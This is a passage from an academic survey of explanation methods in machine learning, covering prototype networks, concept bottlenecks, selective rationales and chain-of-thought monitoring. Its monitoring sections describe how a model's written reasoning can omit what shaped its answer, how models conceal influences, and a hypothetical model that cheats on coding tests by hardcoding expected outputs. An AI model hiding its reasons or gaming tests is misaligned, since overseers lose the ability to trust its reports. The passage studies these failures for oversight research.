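The argument mostly doesn't apply to Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, and the explanation is the whole predictor, so the first two premises don't hold. The rules could still be wrong about whom the police will arrest, but that is a reason to test any model. This reply is weaker for prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, where a neural network must first turn the picture into the prototype matches or concepts that the user sees.

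People who use explanations to correct a model can test the whole system on new photographs and measure how often it is right. That measurement is enough for someone who only wants the name of a bird, but not for a customer who wants to contest a credit decision.

People who want to read a model's reasoning can agree that it needs testing and cite results in its favor, since a component that needs verification can still be the best evidence available. Mayne and colleagues found that their positive result held with different predictors, prompts and baselines. These checks are close to what Barez and colleagues ask for, and Noah Siegel co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using chain of thought for communication, and they discuss the possibility that it is part of the model's computation on hard tasks.

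The harder disagreement is about what to do when nobody has run a suitable test. Investigators of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face may have little to start from except the models' written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a stolen password, they can look for the login in the server's records. The four premises give them a reason to do so before reporting the theft as fact, but no reason to ignore the lead.

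## Does the explanation determine the prediction?

Prototype networks compute a prediction from similarities to stored examples, so they seem the easiest place to find explanations that determine the prediction. But users normally see only the highest similarities, and Soria and colleagues use a small invented network to show how much the others can affect the prediction.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

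The network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. It scores each species by multiplying every similarity by a weight and adding up the results.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photograph A | Similarity, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
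| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor scores 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 = 47 and the royal scores 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115, so the label is "royal penguin". If the system displays only its best match, the user sees a royal's beak, which looks like a good reason for the label. Photograph B has the same best match with the same similarity, but its emperor features are much stronger. The emperor scores 137 and the royal still scores 115, so the label is "emperor penguin". The system would display the same royal's beak for both photographs, so the beak can't determine the label.

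To remedy this, Soria and colleagues add matches to the explanation until those displayed guarantee the label. They call the result an abductive latent explanation, a set of facts about the network's internal representation of an image that is enough to determine the prediction. Their simplest method adds matches from the highest similarity downwards. After each addition, it considers the worst case for the prototypes not yet displayed. It gives those that favour a rival label the highest similarity they could have, which is the lowest one displayed so far, and gives those that favour the predicted label zero. The method stops when the predicted label still beats every rival in this worst case.

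If the explanation for photograph A shows only the royal's beak, the other similarities could be anything from 0 to 8, and in the worst case the emperor would win by 216 to 120. The next match is the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3. Once it is added, none of the remaining similarities can exceed 3. The royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two matches guarantee the label. The neck patch belongs in the explanation because its low score rules out strong evidence for the emperor, although it isn't a reason to think the bird is a royal penguin. For photograph B, the same method needs four of the five prototypes.

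Another version uses the distances between prototypes, which developers can calculate in advance. If a patch of the photograph is at distance 1 from the royal's beak, and the two beaks are 5 apart, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor's beak. One displayed distance therefore limits many others. This version adds pairs of patches and prototypes until they guarantee the label, then tries removing each pair in turn and keeps only those needed for the guarantee.

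### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on several image datasets, with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many prototypes the simplest method needed. The table gives averages.

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
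| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

People won't inspect 239 matches to check a model's identification of one bird. Soria and colleagues agree that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable, but they treat this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a flaw in their method. They also conclude that, except on digits, nearly all explanations that list the ten strongest prototypes are misleading. The averages alone don't establish this, because correct predictions about cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

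The guarantee is also very strict, because it covers combinations of similarities that may never occur in a real photograph. Photograph B, for example, strongly matches both an emperor's beak and a royal's beak, which would be unusual in a real penguin. The large numbers show that a short explanation doesn't logically determine the label, but they don't measure how often real photographs with the same short explanation get different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues' measures of consistency and sufficiency come closer to that.

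The size of the set may be useful even to someone who never reads it, because wrong predictions needed more prototypes wherever the comparison was possible. The difference was especially large with the distance-based version, where correct bird labels needed 671 pairs of patches and prototypes on average and wrong ones needed all 98,000 possible pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size to gauge the model's uncertainty.

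The original method covered only networks that measure similarity by ordinary distance. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the guarantees to newer designs, including some that compare the angles between lists of numbers and some that treat each prototype as a probability distribution. This makes it possible to compare designs by how much a user would have to see. On birds, the simplest method gave these averages:

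| Network | Correct labels | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net does well partly because its final weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so few prototypes affect any one species' score. Its similarities for each patch must also add up to 1. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9, the others total only 0.1, so prototypes left out of the explanation can add little evidence. TesNet was the most accurate of the five and needed less than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so a shorter guarantee doesn't have to mean lower accuracy.

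An average of eighteen matches is still more than most systems display, but a person could check that many before an important decision. The number varied a lot, though (the standard deviation was 38), and on flowers even PIP-Net's smallest sets averaged 103 prototypes. The distance-based versions were often too slow to be practical on birds. One took an average of 41 minutes per explanation for ProtoPNet, and those for TesNet and the Gaussian network exceeded the time limit.

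### Whether a language model's output depends on its concepts

In a prototype network, the complete list of similarities at least determines the label. A language model's answer can depend on things other than its explanation, so even the complete explanation may not determine the answer. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make it possible to measure whether an explanation determines the prediction by requiring that any change to the input that leaves the explanation's concepts unchanged also leave the prediction unchanged.

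They test this with very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. Some directions of change affect the concepts and some affect the prediction. The violation of the requirement is

1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / r,

where Q_c is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions affecting the concepts, Q_f is a similar set for the prediction, and r is the number of vectors in Q_f. The violation is 0 if every direction that affects the prediction also lies among those that affect the concepts, and 1 if the two sets of directions have nothing in common.

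Suppose the input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the only concept is a. The violation is 0 if the prediction is 5a, 1 if it is b, 0.5 if it is a + b, and 0.9 if it is a + 3b.

When Barbiero and colleagues prompted the language model Qwen2.5 to give predictions along with a chain of thought, the violation was consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the information behind the next token is largely independent of the reasoning. This conclusion seems stronger than the measurement allows. A prediction of a + 3b has a violation of 0.9, yet raising a by 3 changes the prediction as much as raising b by 1. A high violation is evidence that the model has other routes to its answer, but the written reasoning may still affect that answer. The measurement also relies on tiny changes to numbers, which are unlike the edits an overseer can make to a text, such as deleting or reversing a step.

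Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, did much better than the chain of thought. Barbiero and colleagues considered only its named concepts and kept the most active ones. The violation fell below 0.1 when they kept about 500, or 1.5% of the named concepts. However, 500 concepts are still far too many for a person to inspect for each token.

Even a violation of 0 wouldn't prove that the concepts produce the prediction. Suppose Steerling also had an unnamed value that always equalled *a*, and its prediction used only that value. The prediction would never change unless *a* changed, so the violation would be 0. But if a user corrected *a* inside the concept layer, the prediction would stay the same. The measure therefore has to be combined with interventions.

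#### What it costs to rely on concepts alone

Barbiero and colleagues also switched off all but Steerling's 16 most active concepts. The violation fell to practically zero, but the predictions got worse, and they don't recommend using the model this way.

To study the loss in performance more carefully, they trained small language models on simple stories, with a library of 623 concepts. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model guessing among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. A model that could predict only from named concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model.

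Adding a residual, as Steerling does, closed most of the gap. But with an unrestricted residual, the output depended much less on the concepts, and editing a concept changed it only about a third as much as in the model without a residual. Barbiero and colleagues' own design avoids some of this by training the concept part on its own predictions and letting the residual learn only what that part got wrong. This model had the lowest perplexity of the four with concept layers, and editing its concepts had about twice as much effect as with the unrestricted residual.

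They present these results as evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design. But when they switched off the residual in their own model, its perplexity rose to roughly that of the model with concepts alone. The concepts therefore didn't determine the good predictions, which still depended on information outside them. The design mostly preserves the effect of a correction. If lowering "round" takes 0.5 off the score for "apple" in the concept part, it should also take about 0.5 off in the full model.

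### When a model needs its reasoning but leaves out a cause

Emmons and colleagues argued that monitors mostly fail when a model did not need its written reasoning, because the text may then only justify an answer the model already had. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, object that a model may need its reasoning for the answer but not for what the monitor is looking for.

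They distinguish several levels of necessity. In their example, a model diagnoses patients and a monitor checks whether age influenced the diagnosis.

- At Level 0, the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without writing anything.
- At Level 1, the model needs to write to reach the diagnosis, but not necessarily to take age into account. It might convert the laboratory results into familiar units step by step, then adjust for age in a single pass through its layers at the end.
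- At Level 2, the model can't take age into account separately from the written reasoning. For instance, age might slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
- At Level 3.m, taking age into account requires at least m passes in a row that are mainly about age.

A case that meets the conditions of one level also meets those of the levels before it.

#### Counting influences that nobody can observe

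To find out whether the reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers first need to know how often the influence occurred. They can't read this off individual answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random and might have answered differently anyway. Bürger and colleagues instead compare how often the model gives the correct diagnosis with and without a fact in the prompt. They call these rates p₁₁ and p₀₁, where the second 1 means that the model reasons before it answers. The fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

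R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁.

In a hypothetical case, the model reasons about a patient 1,000 times with the patient's sex in the prompt and gets 600 diagnoses right. Without the patient's sex, it gets 450 right. R is (0.60 − 0.45)/0.60 = 0.25, so the patient's sex influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct answers. The true number could be higher, because the model might have used the patient's sex all 600 times and relied on other evidence when it was missing.

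Bürger and colleagues assume that adding the fact to the prompt doesn't make the model more likely to reach the right answer without using the fact. Their score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning gives the fact as a reason, divided by R and capped at 1. With R = 0.25, if the reasoning gives sex as a reason in 3 of the 600 correct answers, the score is (3/600)/0.25 = 0.02.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) examine the same kind of score in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They count an answer as caused by a fact if the model would give it with the fact in the prompt but not without it. They prove that at least a share R of the answers are caused by the fact, even if the fact sometimes pushes the model away from that answer. They also show that the score is only an upper limit on how many of these answers a monitor detects.

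Suppose the reasoning had given the patient's sex as a reason in 120 of the 600 correct answers. The score would be 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. But those 120 could all be among the 150 answers that sex caused, or all among the other 450, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. A high score can therefore greatly overstate the detection rate. A low score still limits how high that rate can be, because with only 3 mentions, a monitor that relied on them would detect at most 2% of the answers that sex caused.

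#### Missing reasons in thyroid diagnosis

Bürger and colleagues applied their method to the language model Qwen3-8B. The model had to choose one of ten thyroid diagnoses based on up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, medication and hormone levels. For each fact, they deleted the sentence containing it and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

Each estimate used 1,000 sampled chains of thought. The researchers used one batch to select cases where the fact made a large enough difference, and a fresh batch to measure the score. Using the same batch for both would have favoured cases where chance had exaggerated the difference.

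They included a case only if the fact raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. To make sure the model needed its reasoning, they also made it answer immediately. For the Level 1 results, they kept only cases where it then gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought used the fact as a reason. Merely repeating that the patient was male did not count. The researchers agreed with 93% to 95% of the judge's labels that they checked by hand.

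In the cases that met these conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average. A note on whether the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, was in question influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. In another collection of medical cases, the reasoning also mentioned the influence of age and sex much too rarely.

These percentages come from cases selected for a noticeable influence, so they aren't estimates for all thyroid patients. Deleting a sentence also changes the wording of the prompt, and language models can be oddly sensitive to wording. Bürger and colleagues guarded against this by reporting an influence only if it appeared in more than five cases with the same diagnosis. They could also have tested for this sensitivity by replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length.

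An influence that the text leaves out may still be legitimate. For example, the normal range for a laboratory result may differ between men and women, and the model may have applied the right range without saying why. Bürger and colleagues also suggest that a fact might subtly bias the reasoning, or that the model might reason about it internally without writing it down. Their results don't show which happened.

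An influence on a model may be harder to detect when nobody has asked the model to hide it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan, 2026) compared nudging a model with a casual remark to instructing it to act on the nudge and conceal it. The remarks still changed the model's behaviour, but in two of the four settings, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower than with the instructions. Perhaps an instruction to conceal something gives the model more to write about in its chain of thought. Adding general instructions that a developer might use to reduce irrelevant bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5% in one case, without removing the influence. Tests that tell a model to hide its reasons may therefore overstate how well monitors work.

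#### Where the influence enters

The thyroid results would be less surprising if the model did its necessary reasoning first and used the patient's sex only at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this possibility by adding the patient's sex late.

They started with a chain of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. At 20 points along it, they stopped the model and made it answer, to find the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the patient's sex to the original prompt but froze the reasoning up to that point, including the model's internal record of it, so the new fact could affect the answer only during the final pass.

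If this late addition had changed the answer as much as giving the fact from the start, the model wouldn't have needed its written reasoning to use the fact. If, hypothetically, giving the patient's sex from the start raised accuracy by 15 points, a late addition that raised it by 14 would point to Level 1. The actual late effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex, which would be roughly 1 point in this example, and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Bürger and colleagues conclude that these failures are at least at Level 2.

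They also repeated the test with only the words frozen, so that the model could process the same text again with the new fact in view. The late effect was still only about 8% of the total for sex and 22% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to work by changing what the model writes. The text apparently helped to determine the diagnosis, unlike reasoning that has no effect on the answer. But someone who read the text would not have learned that the patient's sex had helped to shape it.

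The evidence for this last step is fairly thin, as it comes from 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query, all with the same diagnosis. The broader study covers four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and all its tasks are harmless. Its score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that listed every fact about the patient as a reason would get a perfect score, even though an overseer would learn nothing from the list.

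### Whether stricter necessity helps

Bürger and colleagues think their results are compatible with Emmons and colleagues' experiments, in which models struggled to evade monitors. Those tasks very likely belonged to Level 3.m, because the model had to work at length on what the monitor was looking for. The thyroid tasks required a lot of reasoning, but little or none of it had to be about the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that monitoring becomes reliable when m is large enough.

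The level matters, for example, when a model cheats on a programming task. The model might need pages of reasoning to discover that it can't solve the task honestly, and then write the answers that the tests expect into the program. The reasoning is necessary, but deciding to cheat takes hardly any of it. A more elaborate cheat with many interdependent steps would need its own planning, which would be more likely to appear in the text.

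Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity is about harmful behaviour that itself requires long reasoning, so the thyroid results don't contradict it. But those results are evidence against assuming that the reasoning will reveal whatever shaped the answer just because the task is hard.

The hypothesis about Level 3.m is still untested. Bürger and colleagues ran no experiments at that level, and they infer the level of Emmons and colleagues' tasks rather than measuring it. Even if a model must devote many passes to a plan, it could produce unrelated words during those passes instead of writing about the plan. Bürger and colleagues exclude models that have strong control over their reasoning text, that reason illegibly, or that developers have trained directly against a monitor. They recommend measuring the level of dangerous behaviours next, because their tests used only harmless substitutes.

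## Does the explanation carry only what it appears to say?

An explanation that fully determines a prediction can still mislead if it carries hidden information. Selective rationales are a good test case because the predictor receives only the words that the generator picks from a document.

### A full stop that means "positive"

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that had to decide whether a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance. The generator selected a single full stop as its rationale, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". They admit they cherry-picked the example, but it shows how a meaningless rationale can lead to a correct prediction.

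Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains both a full stop and a comma. The generator reads each whole review and correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It passes on only a full stop if it classifies the review as positive, and only a comma if it classifies it as negative. The predictor then receives full stops from 475 positive reviews and 25 negative ones, so it learns that a full stop means "positive" and is right 95% of the time. Since every review contains a full stop, receiving one is evidence of a positive review only because of how the generator chose it.

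This system passes some of the earlier tests. The full stop determines the prediction, and reviews with the same rationale always get the same label, so the explanation is consistent. The sufficiency test reveals the problem. All 1,000 reviews contain a full stop, but only half of them get the label "positive", so the score is 0.5. Sufficiency is much harder to check when the rationale is a longer phrase that appears in only one document.

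#### How the two networks come to share a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trace the problem to training the two networks together. Training rewards accurate predictions from short selections, but it doesn't require the selected words to be good evidence on their own. The generator can therefore do the classification itself and pass the answer to the predictor through the words it selects.

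They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution under this kind of training never selects more than one feature. With ten digits and 784 pixels, for example, the generator could select one particular pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. The pixel's position would then give the answer, whatever its colour. When they trained an existing method called L2X to select a single pixel from each handwritten digit, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all the pixels.

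The choice of evidence can also reveal a fact that the explanation omits. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The heart scan is the best evidence if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal. Otherwise, the chest X-ray is best. The generator can read the troponin result and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it receives, but the explanation the doctor sees doesn't include troponin. In artificial data where one feature played the role of troponin, L2X selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case.

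A bad selection can also persist without being a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) uses a document with two sentences, the first of which is better evidence. If the generator happens to start by selecting the second sentence, the predictor learns to use only that one. The paper illustrates this with the following losses, where lower is better:

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
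|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Once both networks have settled on sentence 2, neither can lower the loss by changing alone. The loss rises from 2 to 10 if only the generator switches, and to 20 if only the predictor does. Both would have to switch together to reach the better solution.

Gradual changes may not help either. The paper proves that the loss is a concave function of the generator's selection probabilities, even if the predictor always adapts as well as it can, so the loss can rise before it falls as the generator shifts from one sentence to another. For example, the loss might be 2 when the generator always selects sentence 2, 3 when it selects each sentence half the time, and 1 when it always selects sentence 1. Training that only moves towards lower loss would stay at 2. The proposed remedy adds a second predictor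 during training that receives all the sentences with different weights, which gives the generator some information about the sentences it has not been selecting.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from poor selections. They trained a generator to select about 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for accuracy, then trained a predictor on those fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on complete reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence about the rating.

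However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had mostly learned accidental patterns in the training data. Ordinary testing would catch that, but it would miss the code in the digit experiment because the code worked on images that neither network had trained on.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent such patterns by adding a third network, an attacker, trained to find selections that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If a full stop from a negative review makes the predictor answer "positive", training then teaches the predictor to give both answers equal probability when it receives that full stop, so the generator no longer benefits from selecting it.

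#### Reading the rationale without knowing the code

Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X to detect these codes. They train a separate evaluator on inputs where each feature has a 50% chance of being removed. A random selection can't reveal the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the values of the remaining features. They then give it the features the generator selected. If the original predictor does well and the evaluator does badly, much of the predictor's accuracy probably came from the code.

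The evaluator must not train on the generator's own selections. An earlier test trained a new model on them, but such a model can learn the code too and confirm a meaningless rationale.

The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that each system labelled correctly. INVASE and BASE-X also train the two networks together. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code.

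| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With only the single pixel L2X selected, the evaluator scored close to the roughly 10% it would get by guessing. The intermediate scores are harder to interpret because the evaluator received about 392 of the 784 pixels on average during training, and practically never as few as one. For any method that selects few pixels, some of the drop may therefore reflect unfamiliar inputs rather than a code in the choice of pixels. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each set of features, but nobody could train a separate model for every possible subset of the 784 pixels.

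The same problem appeared in a medical task. The three jointly trained methods were right at least 73% of the time about whether a chest X-ray showed an enlarged heart. Using the regions they selected, the evaluator was right only 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, while the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

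### What a concept score can carry

In a concept bottleneck, the developers choose which concepts the model sends. But the model usually sends a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact score can carry extra information.

Researchers measure this leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let c_i be the true value of a concept, ĉ_i the model's score for it and y the correct answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage:

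- Task leakage occurs when the score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does, so that I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y).
- Interconcept leakage occurs when the scores for two concepts contain more information about each other than their true values do, so that I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) > I(c_i; c_j).

They divide these quantities by measures of total uncertainty, so that each leakage score runs from 0 to 1. For task leakage, the score is

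max(0, I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees a concept.

Parisini and colleagues study an artificial task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. In an invented medical version, a patient should see a surgeon if an X-ray shows bone spurs or a narrow joint. The four possible combinations are equally common, and the model scores spurs as follows:

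| Spurs | Narrow joint | Should see a surgeon | Model's score for spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

If a radiologist reads every score above 0.5 as "spurs", the model is always right about spurs. But a score of 0.4 also shows that the joint is narrow and that the patient needs a surgeon. Knowing whether the patient actually has spurs provides 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the referral, whereas the score provides all of them. The task leakage is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

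The label predictor could then ignore the score for narrowing and refer everyone whose spurs score is above 0.25. A radiologist examining the second kind of patient might confirm that there are no spurs and change the spurs score from 0.4 to 0. The correction is accurate, but it cancels a referral that the patient needs. If the radiologist entered the correct values for everyone, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

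Sending only yes or no would prevent this, because 0.1 and 0.4 would both become "no". Parisini and colleagues call this design a hard bottleneck. In their experiments, hard bottlenecks with separately trained parts had leakage scores close to zero.

#### Perfect scores can hide leakage

Parisini and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in images of simple 3D shapes. They trained two models that differed only in how much weight the training gave to getting the concepts right. Both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the final answer. When every concept score was replaced with its true value, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, while the other did 67.4 percentage points worse. Checking only the accuracy of the concepts and answers would not have revealed this difference.

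Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the correlation between task leakage and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. If correct interventions make a model worse, its concepts have leaked, but good results after an intervention don't rule out leakage.

Missing concepts are a common cause of leakage. A model might recommend cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model can detect signs of spread that none of its concepts describes, training will reward it for including them in the aggressiveness score. A doctor would then see an aggressiveness score that also reflects spread. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from several datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

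Oversimplifying the label predictor can have a similar effect. Developers often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights. But if the answer depends on combinations of concepts, a linear predictor may be unable to represent them, so the encoder calculates the combinations and includes them in the scores. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons of this kind. The weights are still easy to read, but the scores they multiply contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

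Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega measured leaked information more directly in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They left some relevant facts about each image out of the list of concepts, then trained one network to predict those facts from the true concepts alone and another to predict them from the true concepts plus the model's internal representation of the concepts. If the second network predicted better, the representation contained information beyond its concepts.

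On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, a standard bottleneck's representation removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network's representation. On another set of simple images, the figures were 18.1% for the bottleneck and 45.5% for the ordinary network, and on images of birds both were 3.8%. So a bottleneck sometimes filters out much of the information about omitted facts, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

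Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any part of the representation that its concept couldn't predict. With the strongest penalty, leakage on MPI3D fell to zero, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts were poor evidence for the answer and the original model had relied on information outside them. On birds, where the concepts were more useful, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a bad result, because it reflects less use of hidden information, but it might be a problem for a doctor who needs the right diagnosis.

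### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) bases the most thorough defence of leakage on that loss of accuracy. Most real sets of concepts are incomplete, because expert labels are expensive and developers can't always predict which concepts will matter. A model that has to recognise reptiles, for example, will do badly if its concepts don't include scales. Language models can suggest concepts automatically, but the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because users care a great deal about accuracy.

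He calls leakage "benign" if the representation retains the information about the answer that the concepts miss, and keeps each concept's own information in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. In the surgeon example, the model could keep 0 or 1 for spurs and put its evidence of narrowing in a separate value. Correcting the spurs value would then leave the evidence of narrowing intact.

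To encourage this, the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model's prediction error on each training example when all its concept values are replaced with the correct ones. As in independent training, the label predictor is trained on correct values, while the rest of the representation learns to provide the information those values miss. Training doesn't directly enforce the second condition. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where the correction appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

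His main experiment used a bird dataset with only 22 of its usual 112 concepts. One model had a value for each of the 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. Correcting the concepts raised this model's accuracy when it was trained with the extra term, but hardly helped otherwise. With the term, the model was also much more accurate than a bottleneck with separately trained parts and no side channel, even before any corrections (73.31% against 47.61%). The two models recognised the concepts about equally well.

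Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the models used the concepts by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, even though the leaky model had 500 extra inputs. Two bottlenecks without a side channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. When the leaky model was trained without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. He asks why researchers who call the model without leakage interpretable shouldn't say the same of the leaky model trained with the extra term.

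This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The surgeon example fails because correcting the concept destroys the leaked information, and a better design can avoid that. A partial explanation can also be useful, while an inaccurate model with a complete explanation may be no use at all.

#### What an overseer still can't tell

Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the right answer. A hard bottleneck with 22 concepts may often predict the wrong bird, but those 22 values completely determine its prediction. A customer contesting a credit decision needs that kind of explanation, which a model with 500 unnamed values can't give.

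The comparison of weights doesn't show how much the unnamed values matter either. Suppose five named concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed values each add 0.1. The five largest weights could all belong to named concepts, but those concepts would add only 10 points in total, while the unnamed values would add 50.

Better accuracy after corrections also can't establish on its own that leakage is benign, because a model can learn to respond well to corrections for the wrong reason. Some leaky models represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and correcting the concept selects the appropriate list. Since the encoder produces both lists from the image, it can learn to put more information about the species in the list that is probably right. A correction then helps partly because it selects the list with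 more hidden information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of the five datasets they tested, including the bird dataset. It doesn't apply in the same way to the model with 500 separate values.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can include shortcuts, such as a background that happened to accompany a species in the training photographs, but he regards this as a problem with neural networks in general and doesn't try to solve it. It matters to an overseer even if it isn't specific to concept bottlenecks, because the bottleneck was supposed to make shortcuts visible and the unnamed values can conceal them. He also calls for better ways to measure benign leakage, since the mutual information in his definition is hard to estimate for large representations. Until developers have such a measure, an overseer can confirm that corrections usually help but not that the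 leakage is benign.

### Similar to the network and similar to the eye

A prototype network's explanation, such as "this wing looks like that wing", seems to identify a resemblance that a person can see, but the network compares lists of numbers. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that two images can be close in the network's representation without looking alike, or look alike without being close. They found that specially designed noise, and even JPEG compression artefacts, could make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading.

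Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, had offered evidence that the two kinds of similarity generally agree. When they looked up the image patches closest to a prototype, the patches usually showed the same thing. One prototype's closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. But they searched only photographs of birds, so they couldn't tell what else the network would treat as similar.

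Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this with ProtoViT, a later prototype network. They took trained bird classifiers and replaced each prototype with the most similar patches from photographs of cars. After some further training, the classifiers had to identify birds by their similarity to parts of cars. Baniecki and Biecek also did the same with photographs of bird species that were not in the original dataset. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that each version labelled correctly.

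| Image network | Original prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy when its prototypes came from cars, while the smallest lost 6.7. For the best network, cars worked as well as unfamiliar birds, though the researchers had only 2,044 photographs of those birds to search for close matches. The choice of patches did matter. The best network's accuracy was 74.5% when the researchers assigned car photographs to species at random instead of searching all of them for the closest matches.

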